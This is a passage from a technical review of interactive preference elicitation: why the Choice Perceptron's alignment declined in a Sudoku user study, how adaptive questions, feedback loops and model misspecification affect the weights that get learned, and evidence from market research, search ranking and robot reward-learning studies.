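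MACHOP avoids questions with obvious answers by requiring the second option to be better than the first on at least one feature. Foschini and colleagues noticed that with the Choice Perceptron, the second option was often no better on any feature. People can answer such a question without weighing one feature against another, so the system learns very little from the answer, but the update still changes the weights.

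Questions with obvious answers can make the learned model worse. Suppose the system has already learned the true weights in the earlier example of explanations A and B, 0.5 per fact and 2 per constraint. It then asks questions in which the second option is the same as the first but uses one more fact, and the person always picks the shorter one. With unscaled features and a step size of 0.1, each answer raises the weight of a fact by 0.1. After six answers the weight is 1.1, which puts A's learned cost at 10.8 and B's at 10.4. The system now recommends B, the worse explanation for this person, although every answer was correct. Foschini and colleagues do not report how often participants faced such questions, but they could cause a late decline in alignment even without tiredness or noise.

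The other difference may be how the methods rescale the features. Without rescaling, the weights of features with large counts would change much more than those of features with small counts. The default approach divides each count by an estimate of its highest possible value. MACHOP uses local normalisation, which divides each count by the larger of the two counts in the current pair. If one explanation uses a single distant row constraint and the other uses none, local normalisation makes the difference 1, the largest possible. With the default approach and an estimated maximum of 5, the difference would be 0.2.

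The choice of scaling therefore affects how much damage a careless answer can do. Under local normalisation, even two nearly identical options can produce a large step. Foschini and colleagues adopted local normalisation for their later experiments, but they don't say whether this included the Choice Perceptron in the user study, or what step sizes they used with participants. On simulated Sudoku users, the best step size for the Choice Perceptron was 0.1 with default scaling and 0.5 with local normalisation. MACHOP's best step size was also 0.5, but it was 10 in a faster version that fixed the order of the cells in advance.

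The simulations suggest that exploration accounts for only a small part of MACHOP's advantage. Its extra weighting of important and untested features reduced regret by about 40 per cent compared with a version that had only the other two changes. MACHOP's final regret on Sudoku was 0.4, so the version without the weighting must have had a regret of about 0.7, compared with 2.0 for the Choice Perceptron. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rule against obvious questions and, if the Choice Perceptron used the default scaling, from local normalisation. That rule lowered regret in seven of the eight combinations of puzzle and scaling that Foschini and colleagues tried.

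A user study of versions with only some of the changes would show which change prevents the decline. A good first test would be to add only the rule against obvious questions to the Choice Perceptron, since that leaves the distance measure and the exploration schedule as they are.

### The simulated users

Foschini and colleagues ran both methods for 100 questions on ten simulated users, with five runs each. Besides Sudoku, they used logic-grid puzzles, in which the solver uses written clues to work out, for example, which house someone visited in which month.

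| Average relative regret after 100 questions | Choice Perceptron | MACHOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 3.8 | 0.9 |

A relative regret of 2.0 means that the chosen explanations have three times the penalty of the best ones under the user's true weights. A few very bad results raise the Choice Perceptron's average regret. Its highest regret was 13.9 on Sudoku and 27.4 on logic grids, compared with 2.7 and 3.8 for MACHOP. In the user study, the Choice Perceptron also did very badly for some people and well for others.

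These results do not show whether regret rose between 30 and 50 questions, because Foschini and colleagues describe it only after all 100. Recording it along the way would have been an easy check. Simulated users' preferences never change, so a rise in regret after 30 questions would have suggested that the method itself caused the fall in alignment in the user study.

A steady curve would be harder to interpret, because the simulated users differ from real people in ways that could hide the problem. They state no preference with probability exp(−g), where g is the gap in true cost between the two options. This is 90 per cent at a gap of 0.1 and 5 per cent at a gap of 3. The weights don't change after such an answer, so the system avoids most of the nearly random answers it would otherwise learn from. Real people may feel that they ought to choose. Their preferences are also probably less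 extreme. Each true weight in the simulations is a power of ten between 0.01 and 100, so one feature can matter up to 10,000 times as much as another. Foschini and colleagues found that the program produced questions up to ten times faster for real users, which they attribute to some simulated users preferring complex explanations.

Earlier simulations of the Choice Perceptron show little sign of a lasting decline when users compare pairs. In the experiments by Defresne and colleagues, average regret on both tasks was lower after 100 questions than when it first reached 10 per cent, although it may have risen in between. Dragone and colleagues reported a late rise only when users chose among four options.

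### Publication and follow-up

Foschini and colleagues published the AAAI version in March 2026, with the same user-study results and explanation of the decline as the preprint. It adds no test of the change between 30 and 50 answers. The preprint links to the code but doesn't mention releasing the participants' answers. With those answers, other researchers could check both the fit and the individual changes.

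No replication of the user study appears to have been published by October 2026. *From CP Modeling to Preference Elicitation in HMLV Assembly Problems* (Foschini, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) adapts pairwise elicitation to industrial assembly and compares it with methods based on trade-offs, but does not repeat the Sudoku experiment.

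## What happens when the model chooses its own questions

Foschini and colleagues attributed the decline to too much exploitation. If they are right, the problem lies in the data as much as in the update rule. A system that keeps showing the options it rates highest determines which comparisons the person makes, and so which of its weights the answers can correct.

### How the questions narrow

In one example, three options have three features each, and lower values are better for every feature. The person's true weights are (1, 1, 2). After some early mistakes, the system has learned (1, 1, 6), so its third weight is three times the true value.

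| Option | Features | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | (4, 2, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| F | (3, 3, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| G | (1, 1, 1) | 4 | 8 |

G is the best option. In round 10, the Choice Perceptron gives low cost nine times the weight of distance. It shows E first. To choose the second option, it scores F at 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 2 = 5.2 and G at 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 5 = 6.7. It picks the option with the lower score, so the person compares E with F rather than G.

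Neither E nor F has any of the third feature, so whatever the person answers, the third weight stays at 6, G stays in last place, and the system asks about E and F again in round 11. With these weights, the system would have shown G only in rounds 1 and 2, when distance still counted for at least half. The person would pick G over E about seven times in eight, and with a step size of 0.05, five such choices would put G first, but the system never offers that comparison.

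The system gets completely stuck in the example above because the three options never change. A new puzzle or search brings new options, and some of them will differ on the third feature even if the system always shows the options it ranks highest. Elicitation over a series of Sudoku steps naturally includes some of this variety, so the system is less likely to get completely stuck there than in a fixed catalogue.

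### How much one answer can teach

Suppose two options differ in a single feature by an amount d, and the person's true weight for it is w, with higher scores now being better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks the option with more of the feature with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−wd)). The slope of the log-likelihood measures how strongly an answer pulls the estimate of w up or down. It is (1 − p)d if the person picks that option and −pd if they pick the other. The average of its square is the Fisher information, the standard measure of how precisely an answer can pin down w:

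I = p·(1 − p)²d² + (1 − p)·p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

After n such questions, a good estimate typically has an error of about 1/√(nI). With a true weight of 1, the formula gives these values:

| Difference in the feature | Chance of picking the better option | Information per answer | Questions needed to match one with a difference of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 3.3 |
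| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 1.2 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 0.0045 | 43 |

About 79 questions whose options differ by 0.1 on a feature provide as much information as one question whose options differ by 1. If the feature's true weight is 1, twenty questions with a difference of 1 leave a typical error of 0.5 in the estimated weight. Twenty with a difference of 0.1 leave an error of 4.5, which is too large for the system to tell whether the person likes the feature. Very large differences also provide little information, because the answer is predictable. Under this model, the most informative question is one where the person picks the option they value less about one time in twelve.

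When options have several features, an answer gives information only about one combination of the features' weights, determined by how the two options differ. If a feature has the same value in both options, the answer gives no information about its weight, as happened with the third feature above.

Close calls are informative and near-duplicates are not, though the two are easy to confuse. E and F are a close call because they have the same true cost but differ in two features. The person picks each option about half the time, which shows that the person would trade one unit of the first feature for one unit of the second. In the formula, p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the options tie. Near-duplicates are uninformative because d is small.

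### The same answers, two learners

The Choice Perceptron's step is proportional to the difference between the options, so questions about near-duplicate options move its weights very little, and that movement is mostly noise. With a true weight of 1, the useful part of the movement overtakes the random part after about 4 answers if the options differ by 1, but only after about 400 if they differ by 0.1. At a step size of 0.05, though, twenty of these near-duplicate questions typically shift the weight by only about 0.02. They waste the person's time more than they damage the model, unless the system rescales small differences into large ones, as local normalisation can.

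Close calls are riskier for this rule. The true gap between the first two weights is zero, and the system starts with that value, but each answer about E and F moves its estimate up or down by 0.1 at random. A model that computes the likelihood and refits to all the answers estimates the gap from the same random answers. The table shows the typical error of each method, ignoring any effect of earlier answers on the refitted model.

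| Answers about E and F | Choice Perceptron, step size 0.05 | Likelihood model refitted to all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 80 | 0.89 | 0.22 |

The perceptron's error grows with the square root of the number of answers, while the other model's error shrinks at the same rate. The perceptron's drift can lead to a wrong choice once the options change. Suppose the person next needs one of two new options, (2, 4, 0) with a true cost of 6 or (4, 1, 0) with a true cost of 5. The system picks the wrong one if it overrates the first weight relative to the second by more than 0.4. The typical error is too small to cause this after 10 answers but large enough after 40, if it is in that direction.

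This decline comes late, in a system whose user has fixed, perfectly linear preferences and never gets tired. It occurs only with a constant step size and a long run of choices between options that the user values almost equally but that differ in their features. In practice, "no preference" answers would limit the decline, and so would the other options that the system starts to show once its weights have drifted far enough.

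### Why selection need not mislead

A system that picks its questions in light of earlier answers collects a lopsided sample, and this sounds as if it must distort the result. For a learner that uses the likelihood correctly, it doesn't. The probability of everything that happened in an elicitation is a product over the rounds:

∏ P(question t | earlier questions and answers) × P(answer t | question t, weights)

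The system chose each question using only the answers it already had, without access to the true weights. The first factor is therefore the same for every setting of the weights, and it cancels when the learner compares settings. *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* makes this argument for conjoint analysis, the branch of market research that estimates how much buyers value each feature of a product. It concludes that a likelihood-based analysis can ignore how the questions were chosen. Bayesian methods do this automatically.

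The argument holds only if the learner includes every answer that influenced the choice of questions and its model of how people answer is right. When no setting of the weights matches the person, the choice of questions also determines which errors the fitted model makes. The argument doesn't apply to the Choice Perceptron even when both conditions hold, because that algorithm doesn't compute a likelihood.

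The argument also doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the best option. A Bayesian system that asked only about E and F would never learn the third weight, but its uncertainty about that weight wouldn't shrink, and its average performance would level off rather than fall. A skewed sample doesn't necessarily do harm either. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* found that it had a benefit for flexible models, though a linear function with twelve weights isn't very flexible.

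### Adaptive questions in market research

Market researchers encountered the effects of adaptive questions decades ago. Adaptive conjoint analysis, a method that Sawtooth Software sold, asks people to compare two products and rate how strongly they prefer one. It picks the pairs that its current estimates rate as most nearly equal. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, show that this rule makes the estimated weights too large and inflates small weights by a greater proportion than large ones.

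The argument uses a product with two features, illustrated here with invented numbers. The true weights are 3 and 2. The person first says how much more feature 1 is worth than feature 2. The true answer is 1, but their answer is 2 points too high or too low, with equal probability. They answer all later questions correctly. The method then chooses a question about whichever feature now seems less valuable, because its estimated value is closer to zero.

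| First rating | Next question | Estimate for feature 1 (true value 3) | Estimate for feature 2 (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Value of feature 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| −1 | Value of feature 1 | 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Average | | 4 | 3 |

Both averages are 1 too high, which is a third of the larger weight and half of the smaller one. The method directly measures whichever feature the first error made look small, which corrects that estimate but leaves the other one too high. If the method always asked about feature 2, the estimates for feature 1 would be 5 and 1, which average to the correct weight of 3. Hauser and Toubia compare this bias to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize most.

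They then simulated 1,000 respondents who all had the same ten weights, ranging from 10 to 100, and each answered 20 questions. The estimates were about 18 per cent too high for the two smallest weights and 11 to 13 per cent too high for the rest. Most of this error doesn't affect which product ranks first, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the ranking. After rescaling, the two smallest weights were 5.6 per cent too high and the others were within 1.4 per cent of their true values. The remaining error can still change a decision. In the simulation, one feature of a laptop bag was worth $150 to buyers but the estimate was $142, so a firm that could make it for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

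Hauser and Toubia also tracked the bias as the number of questions grew, which few studies in this area do. It rose for about the first 20 questions, then levelled off and fell slightly up to the fortieth. Dropping the rule about near-ties cut the average bias from 4.21 to 0.11. The bias also became insignificant when they drew new random errors for the same questions, so that the questions no longer depended on the errors in the answers. They warn that the growing bias can be mistaken for a real change in what people want.

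The bias in the weights grew as questions accumulated, but this does not show a late decline, because the study did not measure the quality of the chosen product. A drop in random error could outweigh the added bias. The bias also depends on people giving ratings. For questions where people only choose, Hauser and Toubia tested a different adaptive method and found no significant difference in bias from a fixed set of questions. Its questions were also 3 per cent more efficient, meaning they gave slightly more precise estimates.

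As the information formula shows, near-ties affect choices and ratings differently. A choice between tied options is as uncertain as it can be, so the answer carries more information for a given difference in features. A rating has the same random error however far apart the options are, so a tie doesn't make it more informative. Also, if the predicted answer to every question is zero, doubling all the weights changes no prediction, so the questions can't determine the overall size of the weights. In the simulations, near-ties reduced efficiency by about 26 per cent.

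The results from real respondents were less clear. Of 168 people who answered 16 questions about laptop bags, 80 got adaptive questions and 88 got a fixed set. The adaptive group's estimated weights were 42 per cent larger on average, but the differences varied by feature, with some weights much larger and others much smaller. The adaptive group's answers also contained 16 per cent more random error, contrary to the common belief that hard questions make people think more carefully. But the two groups were different people, and Hauser and Toubia treat the comparison of weights as only suggestive.

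The likelihood argument concerns what one set of answers supports, while Hauser and Toubia averaged over many repetitions with the same true weights. Their simulation therefore doesn't contradict the argument, even though they estimated the weights by least squares, which is the maximum-likelihood method when errors are normally distributed. A Bayesian learner with an accurate prior would be right on average over the people the prior describes, though not for each of them separately.

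Another of their simulations is harder to reconcile with the likelihood argument. In it, a Bayesian method that pools information across respondents underestimated the average weights. The adaptive method also uses ratings that people give before the comparisons start. If the estimation left out those ratings, the argument's first condition failed, which could explain the bias.

### Learning from corrections

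Coactive learning, in which the person improves the system's suggestion, is closer to the Choice Perceptron because it uses almost the same update. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, call the basic algorithm the preference perceptron. In every round it suggests the option with the highest estimated utility, without deliberately exploring.

A model that chooses its own questions still learns well, partly because the person brings in options of their own. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this with recordings of 16 students who used Google to answer ten questions. They made a corrected ranking by taking the results a student had clicked and moving them to the top, and had five assessors judge the results. The corrected ranking was better than the original for about 60 per cent of the queries and worse for about 10 per cent. Some students had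 unknowingly received their results in reverse order or with the top two swapped, and their clicks were also accurate, so poor suggestions did not spoil the feedback.

The preference perceptron also leaves its weights unchanged when the person returns its suggestion unedited, because the difference between the two versions is zero. The Choice Perceptron still updates its weights when the person picks the option it already scores highest.

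To allow for bad feedback, Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that each correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap to the best option, minus a shortfall ξ. Their bound on average regret is then

(average of ξ) / α + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

with R and w* as in the bound for the Choice Perceptron. The second term shrinks as the rounds go by and the first does not have to. If the shortfall averages 0.1 and α is 0.5, the bound never falls below 0.2. That is a plateau, at a height that depends on the quality of the feedback.

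In their experiment with noisy feedback, average regret settled above zero, whereas it approached zero in the noise-free version. The experiment used a Yahoo data set of searches and web pages with relevance grades from 0 to 4. A simulated user looked at the top ten pages and moved the five with the highest grades to the top. No linear function can reproduce the grades exactly, so the feedback partly conflicted with the model.

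They also compared the perceptron with a ranking support vector machine, a standard method, which they refitted to all the feedback each time the amount of feedback grew by 10 per cent. The support vector machine had higher regret than the perceptron over most of the run and took 20 hours, compared with 30 minutes for the perceptron. Refitting to all the answers therefore doesn't guarantee better results, at least when the system's own suggestions have shaped the data.

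A late decline may not show up in average regret, so these results are only weak evidence about whether there was a dip like the one in the Sudoku study. They are still good evidence against a large and lasting collapse.

*Stable Coactive Learning via Perturbation* (Raman, Joachims, Shivaswamy and Schnabel, 2013) shows that biased and noisy feedback can make coactive learning algorithms unstable. It proposes slightly altering what the system would otherwise show people, such as a ranking. The paper proves bounds on the average regret of this algorithm and reports that it did substantially better than existing methods, both on benchmarks and in a study with users of a live search engine.

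This is the independent evidence closest to the Sudoku result, because it involves a perceptron that exploits, real people, and a remedy that changes what they see. But an unstable learner may swing up and down or never improve, which is different from improving for 30 questions and then getting worse.

Small alterations, such as swapping the order of two results, can help because people favour whatever comes first. Suppose someone would pick result B over result A 55 per cent of the time in a neutral layout, and the top position adds 10 percentage points. If the system always shows A on top, the person picks B only 45 per cent of the time, and the system learns the wrong order. It then keeps A on top, so the bias persists. If it shows each order half the time, the person picks B 45 per cent of the time in one and 65 per cent in the other, which averages to the correct 55 per cent.

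The same could happen with pairs. If a system always put the option it ranked higher on the left, and people tended to pick the left option, their answers would keep confirming the system's ranking. Adaptive conjoint analysis avoids this by randomly choosing which option goes on each side.

Coactive learning can still work when feedback is biased. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applies the preference perceptron to robot movements, again with a term for biased corrections, and reports that the robot's proposals improve over rounds of feedback. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues later applied the method to language models in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, treating a user's edits to a model's text as the correction.

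### Feedback loops in ranking and recommendation

Search engines and recommenders learn mostly from clicks, and people can only click on what they see. Hofmann (2012) describes the conflict this creates for search engines, where the results that best serve the current search are often not the ones the engine would learn most from. Hofmann developed two ways to balance these aims, one based on a method that learns from pairs of documents and the other on a method that learns from whole rankings. The conflict implies that an engine that always shows the results it currently ranks highest will learn more slowly, or stop learning about some documents, but it gives no reason to expect the engine to get worse.

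A recommender can get stuck suggesting the type of film a viewer likes less. For example, a viewer might like 60 per cent of the suggestions of one type and 50 per cent of another. The system tries each type once, then always suggests the one with the higher success rate. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better type fails on its only trial and the other succeeds. The better type's success rate is then zero, while the other's can fall but never reach zero, so the system never suggests the better type again. The data it goes on to collect only improve its estimate of how much the viewer likes the inferior type.

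This loop makes recommendations plateau. They get worse only if something else also changes, such as the viewer's taste or the weights the system applies to films it hasn't shown.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also tested the preference perceptron on film recommendation, using a million ratings of 3,090 films by 6,040 people. They used half the people to derive features for the films and the other half as simulated users. Without noise, average regret fell considerably within tens of recommendations and continued towards zero. When feedback was based on people's actual ratings, the perceptron again did better than the support vector machine.

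The design makes this a poor test of feedback loops. After each round, the experiment removed both the film the system had recommended and the one the user had returned, so the system could not keep suggesting the films it ranked highest. Over the 1,500 recommendations in the noise-free version, the experiment could remove as many as 3,000 of the 3,090 films. These removals also made low regret easier to achieve, because the experiment compared each suggestion with the best film still available, and few were left towards the end.

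### When a search for improvement stalls

A system can also get stuck by leaving the option it currently rates highest out of its comparisons. Preferential Bayesian optimisation searches for the best option through comparisons, using a model that estimates each option's utility and the uncertainty of that estimate. A popular rule for picking the next pair, qEI, maximises the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the utility of the better option in the pair exceeds the highest estimate so far, counting shortfalls as zero.

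*qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows how this rule can fail. Suppose the current favourite has a known utility of 10, and two untested options, X and Y, are each equally likely to be worth 6 or 11. The person answers without error and chooses at random if the options tie.

| Pair shown | Expected improvement over 10 | Expected utility of the better option | Expected utility of the recommendation afterwards |
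|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite and X | 0.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| X and Y | 0.75 | 9.75 | 10 |

The improvement rule picks X and Y because the pair gives two chances of a utility of 11. But the winner of that pair has an expected utility of only 9.75, so the system keeps recommending the favourite whatever the person answers. Comparing the favourite with X would have revealed whether X is better. Astudillo and colleagues propose a rule, qEUBO, that maximises the expected utility of the better option in the pair, and it selects this more useful comparison. They prove that when answers contain no errors, a pair that maximises this quantity is also the best one to show if only one question remains.

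The improvement rule works well in ordinary optimisation, where the system measures each option on its own and gains nothing by measuring a familiar one again. But a comparison needs a reference point, and the familiar option is usually the best one to use. Early on, before any option has a high estimate, the two rules tend to pick similar pairs. Their choices differ more as the favourite's estimate rises and becomes more certain.

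Astudillo and colleagues tested both rules and several others on six simulated problems with up to seven dimensions and noisy answers. Two of the problems were based on real people's preferences, for sushi and for computer animations of fire. Each run began with four random questions per dimension, followed by 150 that the method chose. When the person compared two options at a time, the qEUBO rule had the lowest regret on five of the six problems. The improvement rule did about as well at first, but its regret then tended to stop falling.

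The improvement rule did worst when the system started with many comparisons between one good option and random others, as a company might have for a product it already sells. Its regret then barely fell, while qEUBO made steady progress. Astudillo and colleagues also prove that on some problems the improvement rule's regret stays above a fixed positive level, however many questions the person answers. Under the same technical conditions, qEUBO's expected regret after n questions shrinks faster than 1/n.

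In the experiments by Astudillo and colleagues, the improvement rule's regret stops falling as questions accumulate. They write that its performance "degrades", but the rule looks worse because its competitor continues to improve. In the trip-planning simulation by Dragone and colleagues, offering four options at once gave worse results after about 40 rounds. Larger sets are not harmful in themselves, however, since four options reduced regret faster than two in the problems where Astudillo and colleagues tried both.

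The Choice Perceptron cannot stall the way the improvement rule does, because the option it ranks highest is always one of the two it shows the user.

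## When the model's assumptions about the person are false

In most of the examples so far, a weighted sum of the features describes exactly what the person wants, the person makes errors at a predictable rate, and their preferences stay the same from the first question to the last. If any of these assumptions is false, a learner can reproduce more and more of the person's answers and still choose worse options.

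### Missing features and the wrong kind of function

A model is misspecified when no setting of its weights matches the person. More answers don't cure this. As answers accumulate, a model fitted by maximum likelihood approaches the weights that make the person's answers most probable on average over the questions asked. If π(q) is the share of questions that are of type q, those weights maximize

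Σ_q π(q) · Σ_a P(a | q) · log P_w(a | q)

Here P(a | q) is the probability that the person gives answer a to question q, and P_w(a | q) is the probability that the model with weights w assigns to that answer. If some w matches the person on every question, it maximizes the sum whatever the shares are. Otherwise, the w that maximizes the sum is a compromise between questions, and the shares determine which ones it fits best. A system that picks its own questions sets those shares, so its choice of questions also affects which weights it learns.

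Suppose a person wants a text of length 4 and can have any length from 0 to 9. The true cost of length x is |x − 4|. The model has one feature, the length, and one weight, so it can only learn that longer is better or that shorter is better. The table shows the weight the model approaches as the number of answers grows without limit, if the person answers according to the Bradley-Terry model.

| Lengths in the questions | Learned cost per unit of length | Recommended length | True cost |
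|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 to 9, every pair equally often | 0.09 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 to 3 | −1 | 9 | 5 |

Between 6 and 9 the model is exactly right, because each extra unit adds 1 to the person's loss. It correctly predicts which option the person prefers in every pair from this range, so a test on new pairs from the same range would show no errors. But it recommends length 0, which has a loss of 4, even though the person has already seen length 7, which has a loss of only 3. Over the full range of lengths, its rule that shorter is better holds for only 25 of the 41 pairs in which one length is better than the other.

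Further questions can only switch the recommendation between 0 and 9. Suppose the Choice Perceptron reaches round 30 with a weight of 0.25 and a step size of 0.1. It shows length 0 beside the runner-up, length 1, and the person picks 1 because it is closer to their preferred length, 4. The weight falls to 0.15. After two more such answers it is −0.05, so the system recommends 9 and shows it beside 8. The person picks 8, the weight returns to 0.05, and the recommendation goes back to 0. From then on the recommendation changes with every answer, even though the person always picks the length they prefer.

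Exploration alone doesn't help, because the model recommends a length of 0 even after questions about every pair of lengths. It needs another feature, such as the square of the length. Weights of −8 on the length and 1 on its square then give a cost of x² − 8x, which equals (x − 4)² − 16 and ranks all ten lengths correctly. The questions still have to cover the range of lengths, because many other pairs of weights also reproduce the answers about lengths 6 to 9.

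These recommendations are bad from the start. Misspecification can cause a late decline only if the questions change along the way. Suppose a person's true penalty is 1 for each fact in a Sudoku explanation and for each of the first three constraints, but 4 for every further constraint. The system starts by asking about a wide range of explanations and settles on a compromise penalty of 2.5 per constraint. It then narrows its questions to explanations with one to three constraints, and the learned penalty falls to 1, which is correct for those explanations.

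The next puzzle offers a choice between two explanations:

| Explanation | Facts | Constraints | True cost | Cost with the early weight (2.5) | Cost with the late weight (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 3 | 9 | 13.5 | 9 |
| Q | 3 | 5 | 14 | 15.5 | 8 |

The early weight leads to P, the better explanation, and the late weight leads to Q. Yet the late weight predicts the recent answers better. For example, the person prefers 2 facts and 3 constraints to 4 facts and 2 constraints, and only the late weight predicts this. It is fair to call this overfitting, because the model has adapted closely to a narrow set of questions and does worse outside it.

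It is less clear that this happened in the Sudoku study. MACHOP also learned a linear function of the same features, and people clearly preferred its explanations to the smallest ones, so a linear function can evidently describe these participants' preferences fairly well. Misspecification could therefore explain the Choice Perceptron's decline only together with some difference between the two methods, such as the questions they asked.

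### Corrections that a robot cannot represent

Experiments with robots show what happens when people give feedback about something the model leaves out. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a robot arm by pushing it while it carried a cup. The standard method in their study, which works much like the Choice Perceptron, changes the weights by a fixed step times the difference in features between the robot's planned path and the path the push implies.

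In two of the four tasks, the robot carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. When the model had no feature for the cup's angle and someone turned the cup upright, the push also changed the arm's height slightly. The robot treated this change as a preference about height and adjusted the weight on height. An earlier paper on the same approach, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), describes the robot as updating its objective in ways the person did not intend.

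Bobu and colleagues compared this method with one that first checks whether the robot's features can explain the push. The second method calculates the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in the features. If the real push was much stronger, the person was probably trying to change something else, and the robot reduces its step accordingly.

When the model lacked the relevant feature, the cautious method had significantly lower regret than the standard method (p = 0.001), and its weights moved around less. When the model had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method. The researchers showed everyone the desired path beforehand and randomized the order of the methods, so differences in taste or a fixed order can't easily explain the result. The study did not test whether the standard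 method gets worse over a long series of corrections.

The cautious method can also make wrong inferences. In a separate test, 12 people showed the robot how to carry a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, but the robot's model had no feature for distance from a person. Some of their movements also happened to stay away from a laptop, which the model had a feature for, so the robot inferred with high confidence that these people wanted to avoid the laptop. Bobu and colleagues also note that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people make errors.

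A single answer in a pairwise comparison gives even less information than a push. A linear model can explain a preference for length 6 over length 7, or for length 1 over length 0, but no single weight explains both. The contradiction therefore appears only when the system has asked both questions. If it narrows its questions too soon, it may never collect the answers that would show its model is wrong.

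### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) reports a problem much like the length example in a simulated robot that feeds a patient. The robot should minimize the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In almost all the training examples the spoon approached from the front, so the signed difference in position worked as well as the distance. The learned reward often relied on the signed difference, so it scored moving the spoon behind the patient's head even higher than bringing it to the mouth.

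They tested this task and two others, reaching for a target and scratching an itch, with 52,326 simulated comparisons for each. A neural network learned a reward from the comparisons, and the robot then learned to maximize that reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
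| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward scored the bad behaviour above the good, so poor training of the robot's behaviour doesn't explain these failures. In the feeding task, the learned reward gave 277 points to the robot's behaviour, whose true score was −27, and 124 points to the behaviour trained on the true reward, whose true score was 129.

The network in this experiment had all the information it needed and could have represented distance, so misspecification was not the main problem. The comparisons did little to favor distance over a shortcut that worked equally well on them. This is like learning from lengths 6 to 9 with both features available.

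In a further experiment, Tien and colleagues did hide something the simulated person cared about, the food, from the feeding robot's reward model. The robot then succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the reward model could observe the food. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward could not observe the food either, yet it succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the missing information mattered for learning the preference and not for doing the task.

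Errors in the answers made these problems worse. Tien and colleagues tried four kinds of error, including random choices under the Bradley-Terry model and a fixed 10 per cent error rate. Accuracy on new comparisons stayed high while the robots' behaviour deteriorated. Some models with 99.5 per cent accuracy produced worse behaviour than models that had 98.5 per cent accuracy and were trained on fewer comparisons. So more data and better predictions can coincide with worse choices, even when the learner does not select its comparisons.

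These numbers probably don't apply directly to the Sudoku study. A neural network can learn many more shortcuts than a function with twelve weights. A robot trained over a million steps can also end up behaving very differently from anything in the comparisons, while a Sudoku solver can only choose among valid explanations of one cell.

### Being wrong about what the person could have chosen

A learner can also have the right features but be wrong about which alternatives the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers to pay more.

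Freedman and colleagues simulated this with a robot crossing grids that contained lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and the robot inferred their preferences assuming they had chosen from a different set of routes. The researchers sorted the cases into classes by how the two sets overlapped and whether the best route overall was available to the person, with 24 cases in each class. They then measured how much worse the robot did than it would have with the correct set.

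The median loss was zero in every class, so the wrong assumption often made no difference to the robot's route. The mean loss was at most about 0.2 in four of the five classes and 2.1 in the fifth, where the largest single loss was 24.7. In that class, the best route was missing from the person's set, and the person's set and the set the robot assumed each contained routes that the other lacked. The person's choice could then be the worst route in the assumed set. If every alternative in that set was shorter and crossed less lava, the robot inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava, the opposite of what they actually wanted.

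Pairwise questions largely avoid this problem, because Freedman and colleagues treat the two options on the screen as the whole choice set. This is an advantage over learning from clicks or demonstrations, but it depends on the person looking at both options. Someone who reads one long explanation, finds it acceptable and picks it without studying the other has not made the comparison that the system records.

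### Errors and fatigue

Any likelihood model needs an assumption about how often people make mistakes. Misjudging the overall amount of error may do little harm. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), using a simulation with 25 policies for allocating housing to homeless people, each policy described by 17 attributes. Their method allows for a certain amount of inconsistency in the answers, and they varied the true amount without giving the system that information.

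When the system chose all its questions in advance, the wrong setting raised normalised worst-case regret by 0.03 on average and made the recommended policy 2.4 places worse in the worst case. When it chose each question based on earlier answers, worst-case regret was practically unchanged on average, and the recommended policy was about half a place worse in the worst case. This is good evidence that not every false assumption is dangerous. But the simulated people had linear utilities, and the model was wrong only about the size of their errors. The simulation didn't test what happens when people become less careful during a session or start making a different kind of error.

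The kind of error matters more than the amount. In the earlier Sudoku example, the person prefers explanation A, with 8 facts and 1 constraint, to explanation B, with 4 facts and 3 constraints, and picks A 88 per cent of the time. Suppose they get tired and stop reading some questions. They might click at random or pick whichever explanation has fewer parts, which here is B.

| Share of questions not read | A chosen, if the rest are random clicks | A chosen, if the rest go to the shorter option |
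|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 88% |
| 25% | 79% | 66% |
| 50% | 69% | 44% |
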